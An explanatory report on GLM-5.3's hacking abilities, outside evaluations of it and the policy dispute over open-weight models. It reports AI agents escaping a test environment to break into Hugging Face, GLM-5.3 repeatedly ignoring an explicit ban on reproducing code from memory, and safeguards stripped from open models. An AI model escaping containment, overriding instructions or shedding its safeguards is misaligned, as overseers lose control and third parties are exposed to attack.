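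GLM-5.3 ranked first on CyberGym, with a lead over Mythos 5 of 0.7 points, which is too small to show that it is the better model on this test. Zhipu ran the 1,507 tasks once, which gives the score a standard error of about 1 point. The other two tests separate the models much more clearly. They suggest that GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding known flaws but well behind them at exploiting flaws.

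The ExploitGym results exaggerate GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3. Zhipu adjusted the time limits to each model's typical speed, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, Kimi K3 needs about six hours to write as much as GLM-5.3 can in two. With roughly equal amounts of text, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and Kimi K3 completed 70.

Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 for part of its new hacking ability, although the model card calls the ability "emergent". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the model's ability to exploit flaws grew more than Zhipu had intended.

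All of this came from post-training. The weights of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, had been public since June, so another well-funded group could have tried similar training. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss for hacking in 2025, none of its methods added more than four percentage points, while Zhipu's post-training added 30 points on ExploitBench. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that a worst-case assessment of one model is a poor predictor of how much further training could improve a stronger one.

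### The flaws Zhipu says it found

Zhipu also launched a site that discloses security flaws found by its GLM models. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) lists a total of 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. The affected software includes the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Zhipu worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

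Reports differ on how serious the flaws are. Axios says that Zhipu classed more than 1,000 as critical or high, while SC Media describes 1,097 as medium to high. Axios credits Zhipu's GLM models in general with finding the flaws, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all of them. How much safer the software became depends on how many flaws its developers have fixed and how many users have installed the fixes, not just on how many flaws the models found.

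### What two weeks could achieve

During the delay, Zhipu gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It planned to add more partners later and to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later published a risk framework with Zhipu, told Reuters that Zhipu appeared to be the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as a reason to delay releasing open weights.

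A delay lets defenders look for flaws before attackers have the model, but two weeks is a short time to fix them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and users still have to install the update.

Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Participants had about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but other organisations did not have the same access. Zhipu argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, and offered to audit selected open-source projects through an initiative called Open Source Shield.

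Zhipu also used the delay to strengthen its safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, these include systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights. Zhipu acknowledged that the other safeguards, and the limits for unverified users, apply only on services it controls.

Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, while it was still delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

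Testing during a delay can prevent a dangerous release only if the developer is willing to cancel the release, and Zhipu had a commercial reason to go ahead. According to KrASIA, Zhipu's shares rose more than 2,000% between their listing in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. They fell 3.6% on the day the company announced GLM-5.3.

### OpenAI's warning

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August, warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

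In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman based much of the warning on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, one of the tests in Zhipu's table, when they escaped from the test environment. OpenAI had turned off the agents' safeguards for the test. Brockman called the incident a preview of what typical attackers would soon be able to do, and urged organisations to improve their security quickly.

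The incident shows that a capable model can break into a real company's systems. But the models involved were closed, and OpenAI ran them with far more computing power than most criminals have. Knight (2026), in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, also notes that OpenAI wants companies to use its AI to scan their systems for flaws. GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor for that work.

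### What outside evaluators found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The Japanese result is useful because Zhipu may not have tested all the models in its own comparison the same way. Its ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are identical to those the British and American institutes published in July. If Zhipu took these scores from the institutes, differences in test setup could account for some of GLM-5.3's improvement.

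In Anthropic's report of 29 September, GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blanco (2026) reports the same counts in *GLM-5.3*. Earlier results on ExploitBench were also close. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July, and Zhipu reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it considered this level of ability too dangerous to release. Anyone with sufficient hardware could now run a model with similar ability, although Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 was well ahead of both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards against misuse, while the safeguards on Claude models withstood their tests.

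Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on simulated attacks with many steps that depend on one another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's scenarios in June, and no other open model had done as well as GLM-5.3. In the successful runs, GLM-5.3 moved between machines in a simulated network, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. Because the count includes any scenario completed at least once, GLM-5.3 may still have failed most of its attempts at those three.

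### Remembered code

In another set of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. According to a review of its successful runs, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them. In some runs this code gave the model an early clue, and in others it supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

This resembles the contamination that can inflate scores on mathematics tests. A model that has memorized the original version of a program can detect what has changed, but this doesn't help with a flaw that has been there since the first version, because no clean original exists. The tests may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 finds new flaws. CyberGym could have a similar problem because it uses known flaws, and a model may have been trained on the corrected code. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed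 models, so it doesn't necessarily mean that closed models are worse than GLM-5.3 at finding flaws.

Zhipu's disclosures are better evidence on this point if the flaws were previously unknown, because the model couldn't have remembered fixes that didn't exist yet.

Irregular then explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. This is a problem for defenders as well as evaluators, because it gives a security team reason to doubt that the model would comply if given access to live systems and told which ones to leave alone.

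### Who benefits from the findings

All four companies that commented on GLM-5.3's hacking ability had a commercial reason to present it as strong. Zhipu was advertising its product. Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing models and restrict access to their most capable ones, so a dangerous open model makes their approach look more responsible. Irregular sells AI security services, and demand for them grows when companies worry about AI attacks.

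Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it would be if they had opposing interests. CAISI and Japan's institute don't sell models, so their findings are especially valuable. Both belong to governments with a strategic interest in Chinese technology, but they reached the same broad conclusion as the companies. There is good evidence that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model at hacking, but much weaker evidence on how much harm or benefit followed its release.

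### Open models in defence

The clearest example of defence with an open-weight model involves GLM-5.2. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company tried to use closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work. The safeguards could not distinguish an attack from an investigation, which also involves handling malicious commands and stolen credentials.

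Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. In a statement quoted by PromptArmor, it said a second benefit was that the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company. A closed model used through an ordinary online service couldn't have provided this benefit, even if it had complied with the requests.

The case shows that open weights can be useful in an emergency, but it doesn't show that defenders needed a model as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 was enough for the investigation, and it helped after the breach rather than preventing it. Developers of closed models could also approve security teams in advance and give them versions that refuse less, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for some customers, but that would not help a company that hadn't registered before an attack. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models,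 because hosting them is central to its business.

There is some evidence that GLM-5.3 itself is being used defensively. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, said that its engineers had tested the model for finding bugs in websites and that its low cost should make it a "boon" for security work. Zhipu launched a service called OpenVuln that uses the model to scan code. These early tests and product announcements don't show how many serious flaws users have fixed with its help.

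GLM-5.3's strengths may favour defenders. It finds and confirms software flaws about as well as the best closed models, and a software maker can often fix a flaw as soon as someone confirms it. An attacker also needs a working exploit and access to a vulnerable system. But defenders have to find and fix many flaws, because an attacker may need only one that remains open.

### Few reported attacks

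Discussing GLM-5.2, security researcher Joshua Saxe argued that open weights let attackers avoid being watched. But GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so running it takes expensive hardware, and an attacker who rents that hardware may still leave a record of the account and payment.

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (July 2026) reported that other security experts expected open models to make attacks like the Hugging Face breach possible within months. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, was less alarmed. In "The cyber risk discourse is broken", published on 6 October, he noted that there was little public evidence of serious attacks with GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. In Blanco's summary, this weakens the case for banning open models. Lambert did not dispute GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and in August he had called the model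 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking skills.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none took place. An exploit doesn't show which model helped write it, and victims often keep breaches private or discover them late. The lack of monitoring that Saxe describes also leaves less evidence to find. When someone misuses a closed model, the developer can find the requests in its records and publish a report. Nobody has such records for a model running on a criminal's own computer, so public reports will tend to undercount attacks that use open models.

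The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against serious attacks if such attacks are likely to become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that criminals have used GLM-5.3 in serious attacks. If such use had a 90% chance of being publicly reported by early October, the absence of a report would lower the probability to 9%. If the chance of a report were only 20%, the probability would fall to 44%. The second case seems closer to the truth, because the model had been available for less than six weeks by then and attacks are hard to trace to a particular model.

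The lack of reports is evidence against the most alarming predictions. If GLM-5.3 had immediately let thousands of unskilled people break into well-defended companies, the wave of breaches would have been hard to miss, even if nobody could tell which model was used. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a gradual increase in attacks, or against a few skilled groups working faster.

Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack came to light before Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, and "open-source agents" may refer to the software that directs a model rather than to the model itself. Even if investigators found GLM-5.3 on an attacker's computer, they would still have to determine whether the attacker could have done the same with an older model.

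Successful defences are just as hard to count. When a company fixes a flaw, nobody can know for certain whether a criminal would otherwise have found it. Most known flaws are never used in an attack, so Zhipu's 2,436 discoveries don't show how many attacks were prevented.

Better evidence could come from measures that don't depend on identifying the model, such as how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws and how many organisations they breach. Comparing these measures before and after late August would still not isolate the effect of GLM-5.3, because other models and the tools around them were improving at the same time.

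## The July 2026 letter and government rules on open weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within two weeks, US officials had accused the company of copying an American model, reporters were describing a possible ban on Chinese open weights, and much of the American technology industry had signed a letter defending open models.

Moonshot ranked its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's low price and near-frontier performance still alarmed investors. US technology shares fell, which Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) compares to the earlier shock over DeepSeek. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *Top AI companies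 say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration was also discussing an outright ban with a small group of advisers.

### The distillation dispute

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* quotes him as saying Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He didn't explain how the government knew this.

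American complaints had been growing for months. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar charge against China in an April memo. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, or about 27 a day per account, a rate that could pass for that of an ordinary busy user.

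If each of those interactions produced 2,000 tokens, the campaign would have yielded about 58 billion. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining. It could still matter a great deal later in training. Olmo 3's midtraining used only 100 billion tokens and more than doubled the smaller model's average mathematics score.

On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also pointed out that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, which would leave little time to copy them. This timing is some evidence against copying during pretraining, which can take months, but little evidence against copying in post-training. Zhipu, for example, turned GLM-5.2's base model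 into GLM-5.3 in about two months.

The spokesperson added that many American companies distil Chinese models. At least one American developer, Ai2, does so openly, training Olmo 3 partly on text from Qwen models. Qwen's Apache licence allows this, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese companies broke its terms of service. It is harder to settle whether such a breach amounts to theft. As CyberScoop notes, American developers trained their own models largely on other people's writing, mostly without consent or payment, and face lawsuits over it.

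Anthropic can see its own accounts, so its figures are reasonable evidence that someone extracted Claude's outputs on a large scale, even though it competes with the companies it accuses. The public evidence that Kimi K3 came from Fable is much weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, and that their government probably knew. It also cites a Forbes report that Chinese labs buy about $500 million of training data a year from American data-labelling firms, so distillation is only one of their sources.

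Kratsios called legitimate distillation "vital" and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests this distinction could let the administration punish particular companies without broadly restricting open weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which Axios says would effectively cut off American access to a company's models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no such listing had followed by mid-October.

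It isn't clear that a listing would do this for models whose weights are already public. The list mainly restricts what American companies may export to a listed firm. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, yet Hugging Face, an American company, could still run GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

Anthropic has tried to make distillation harder. Zhou describes measures from October that stop users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning. The measures also detect bulk extraction and charge suspected distillers for some failed requests. Anthropic says they reduced the amount of reasoning people could extract by 90–99%. It reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, up to 1,000 in every million customers could still be wrongly flagged. Anthropic also asked other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers could otherwise move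 to a less protected service.

### The case for open weights

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on 24 July. Nvidia's copy (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and Palantir. Microsoft's later copy (2026) lists more than 250, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic is on neither list.

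The signatories argue that AI should develop in a similar way to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Open weights let a small company or a university build on an advanced model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for simple tasks. Many firms can adapt and host the same model, so they compete on chips, cloud services and applications as well as on models. Customers can keep control of their data and their customised versions, and are less likely to get locked in to one provider.

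The letter also argues for open weights on safety grounds. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They also argue that outside researchers who can examine a model will find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards. Finally, they think that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because if one is breached, or fails in a way that outsiders can't detect, everyone who depends on it could suffer.

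The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. The letter doesn't mention biological weapons or China, although a possible ban on Chinese models prompted it.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

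Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. Whether that government publishes its weights is irrelevant, because it could train its most dangerous model in secret. Amodei also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, which he thinks open weights may make more likely because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. But barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

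The table compares the two positions.

| Question | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Ban open weights? | No | No |
| Distillation | Targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction | Much the same, aimed at industrial-scale operations |
| Testing | Rigorous evaluation, with protections tied to demonstrated harms | Compulsory before release for all sufficiently capable models |
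| Chip exports to China | Not mentioned | No sales of powerful chips, and a crackdown on smuggling |
| Who gains from wide access | Defenders | Attackers may gain at least as much |
| Effect on safeguards | Outsiders can improve them | Openness may make them harder to develop |

Compulsory testing is the largest practical difference. Amodei would apply the same rule to open and closed models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. The rule could still be harder for open models to meet. If tests show that a closed model is dangerous in biology, its developer can add monitoring, block certain requests and have it tested again. A realistic test of an open model would have to remove its safeguards first, because anyone can remove them after release. Supporters of the letter could fairly call this a conditional ban, though Amodei could reply that it would stop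 only models that had proved dangerous.

The two sides therefore disagree about the burden of proof. The letter's signatories want restrictions to follow demonstrated harms. That standard is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but it works less well for weights, because people all over the world may have copies by the time the harm appears.

An American testing law also couldn't bind Moonshot or Zhipu. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too. In the United States, testing was still voluntary. Forlini reported in late July that the administration was close to publishing a process for companies to submit their most advanced models before release, though they would have no legal duty to do so.

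### Attack and defence in software

The claim that openness helps defenders is most plausible for software. A company can run a model on its own code, fix the flaws it finds and send the corrected version to every customer. Closed models sometimes refuse such work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that guardrails can weaken security by stopping people from finding and patching holes, and cites the closed models that refused to help Hugging Face investigate its July breach. Researchers have similar trouble. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, quotes Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student, who says that some providers give special access to people studying defence but that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get.

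These examples show that defenders need capable models, but not whether everyone should have them. If only vetted defenders get closed models with fewer restrictions, though, the developer decides who counts as a defender.

Some attackers appear to use open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports of breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This case is more specific than most, but it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed without that model.

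Whether a new open model helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how quickly the defenders can act. A cloud company that can update all its servers overnight may gain more than attackers do, while a hospital that updates slowly may only face better-equipped attackers. The letter's general claim is therefore too strong, as would be a claim that attackers always gain more.

### Why biology may be different

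Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting people against it would take years even in the best case.

The difference comes from how a fix spreads. A software maker can write a correction once and copy it to millions of machines, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and distributed before health workers can give it to people one at a time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the first American vaccine authorisation came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. An outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a millionfold in 100 days.

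This argument explains why a biological attack would be so hard to stop, but it doesn't show that an open model would make one much easier to carry out. The 2024 studies that found little added help from language models don't settle the question either, because they are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

Society also has defences outside the model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker whatever model they used. There is a good case for more caution about biology than about hacking until such defences, or methods of leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, are reliable.

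### Whether outside scrutiny improves safeguards

Supporters of open weights often compare models to Linux, the open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison holds up well for finding flaws. Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal activity, retrain it and test safeguards in ways that a closed model's interface doesn't allow. Much of what developers know about how easily people can remove safeguards comes from such work.

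Linux users install a security update because it protects them, but someone who wants help with a crime has no reason to switch from a model that complies to a repaired one that refuses. Outside researchers can therefore improve future models, including closed ones, without making the copies already in circulation safer.

The same access also lets people remove safeguards cheaply. Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400. Özcan and colleagues note that people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a recent preprint that found no current method can withstand every kind of tampering.

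Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face quoted by Hall, argues that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including which files an agent may open and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Companies can use these protections with both open and closed models, but they don't stop a criminal who controls the whole system.

### Concentration of power

According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a "mass concentration of power" and treat the technology as a public good. This argument doesn't depend on whether openness helps defenders, so a person could accept that open weights increase the risk of attacks and still prefer them to having a few companies control the most useful technology.

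Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes roughly this view. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a few private companies are starting to decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, interviewed by Hall, also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Konwinski and Stoica both helped found Databricks, which signed the letter.

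Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns. Neither a company nor a government could so easily take a downloaded model away from its users.

Open weights only partly limit the concentration of power. Few organisations can afford the hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and even fewer can train one. Users also depend on the developer's willingness to publish the next version, and Meta has already kept newer models closed. An open model a few months behind the frontier is mainly a fallback for customers whose closed provider raises its prices or cuts them off.

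### Release in tiers

How strongly Seger's argument and Amodei's worries apply depends on the model. A small open model can spread the benefits of AI with little danger, but tight control might be justified for a model that could help create a pandemic. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues therefore reject a single rule for all open weights. They note that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others.

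One proposal is to base the openness of each release on evidence about its risks. Developers would release less capable models freely, while more advanced ones would face stricter conditions. In the most dangerous fields, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes, much as researchers apply for access to medical databases. Many experts also favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more open as evidence of its safety builds up.

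Restricted weights would be hard to contain, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA showed. Letting verified users run the model on the developer's servers would be safer, but they would lose some of the control and privacy that make open weights attractive.

The tiers also need tests that everyone trusts. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Until developers share a standard, a cautious company can lose customers to a less cautious one without making anyone safer. Tiered release is still the most promising compromise, because it lets governments leave most open models alone and focus on the few that could cause exceptional harm.

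### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia has a growing commercial interest in open models because large customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips. Nvidia would also lose business under the export controls that Amodei supports. Replit, which signed the letter, buys AI models for its coding platform. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese models.

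OpenAI and Google make most of their money from closed models, so their signatures are more surprising. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that dictates which models companies can offer. The two companies signed only after initially refusing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business. Action against distillation would directly protect Anthropic's products, and a large company can more easily afford compulsory testing than a small one. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though it would have helped Anthropic more than any of his proposals. Everyone involved has something to gain, so their motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

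### What governments have done or proposed

| Measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | Effect on weights already released abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NTIA report, July 2024 | Large open-weight models in general | Advice, never binding | None |
| House chairmen's report, November 2026 | Chinese models in federal work and critical infrastructure | Recommendations | Could end some American uses |
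| EU AI Act | General-purpose models offered in the EU | In force | Could limit their supply in the EU, but can't recall every copy |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | 23 AI technologies | Draft | None, because technology already public is exempt |

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reviewed open weights under an order from President Biden. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), it advised the government not to restrict them at that time, but to collect and evaluate evidence about their risks and prepare to act if necessary. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the government has continued to monitor open models. CAISI, another Commerce Department body, tested GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The United States still has no agreed threshold for restricting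 a model based on such results.

### American proposals on Chinese models

By late 2026, the American debate was mostly about Chinese models. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a 50-page report. The report compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

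Bot Mutiny summarises what three companies told the committees or disclosed elsewhere. Airbnb uses versions of Qwen, hosted in the United States, to handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

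DoorDash's answer weakens the comparison with Huawei, because nobody could replace thousands of radio towers so quickly. Airbnb and DoorDash had also paid the Chinese developers nothing, and a model running on American servers doesn't have to send data to China. The chairmen have a stronger argument about tracing, because a customer may not know which model a product contains, as the Cursor case shows.

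Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones of the report's twelve recommendations. The chairmen want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's components. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight programme. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the programme would include access to federal computing resources, which resembles a request in the July letter.

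Other proposals would work through purchasing and publicity:

- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would restrict a named list of Chinese developers at the Department of Defense, along with models "substantially derived" from theirs.
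- The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.
- The administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

The FIREWALL Act and Section 1651 were still proposals in mid-October, when Zhou described them. In November, it was unclear whether the disclosure plan had much support.

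The Senate's rule on derived models could apply more broadly than its supporters intend. According to Zhou, it covers distillation as well as fine-tuning. Whether the Pentagon could use Olmo 3, an American model trained on some data generated by Qwen, might depend on what "substantially" means.

None of these measures would remove weights from the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* points out that most developers of leading open models are outside Washington's reach, and that there is no central way to shut their models off. The proposals could protect federal systems from a flawed or compromised model, but they would do little to stop a criminal from using one.

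### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Developers must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. Open-source developers don't have to do either if they publish the weights and details of the architecture and use a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and share the model. They must still follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

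The licence condition excludes many models that companies describe as open. Under European Commission guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain scale. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would therefore probably not qualify for the exemption.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 FLOPs, and the Commission can designate other models too. Developers of models in this category have to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Using the estimate of 6 × active parameters × tokens, pretraining took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOPs for Qwen3 32B and about 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2, so both fall below the threshold. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would reach it after about 40 trillion tokens. The legal count also includes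 fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which would raise the compute totals for all three models.

A compute threshold is easy to check but fits open models poorly. Distillation and mixtures of experts let developers reach a given ability with less training compute, so a capable and potentially dangerous model could fall below the threshold and avoid the rules tied to it unless the Commission designates the model.

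Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It could order a foreign developer to withdraw an open model from the European market, but a developer with no business in Europe might ignore the order, and people who already had the weights could keep running the model. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act takes account of this difficulty by encouraging developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the people who build on their models, as Özcan and colleagues note.

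### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has mostly encouraged open release. The House chairmen quote an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that open weights and low prices have created a cycle in which wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users.

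On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

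Under the exemption, the controls wouldn't affect Qwen, Kimi or GLM weights that people have already downloaded. They could affect later models, since a developer might need a licence before publishing one that uses a restricted technology. It's impossible to tell from a draft how often officials would refuse a licence, and frequent refusals would undermine the policy of spreading Chinese models abroad.

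China therefore has more direct power over the next major open-weight release than the United States or the EU does. If China began refusing licences, a company such as Airbnb could keep using its current version of Qwen but might have to look elsewhere for a better model.
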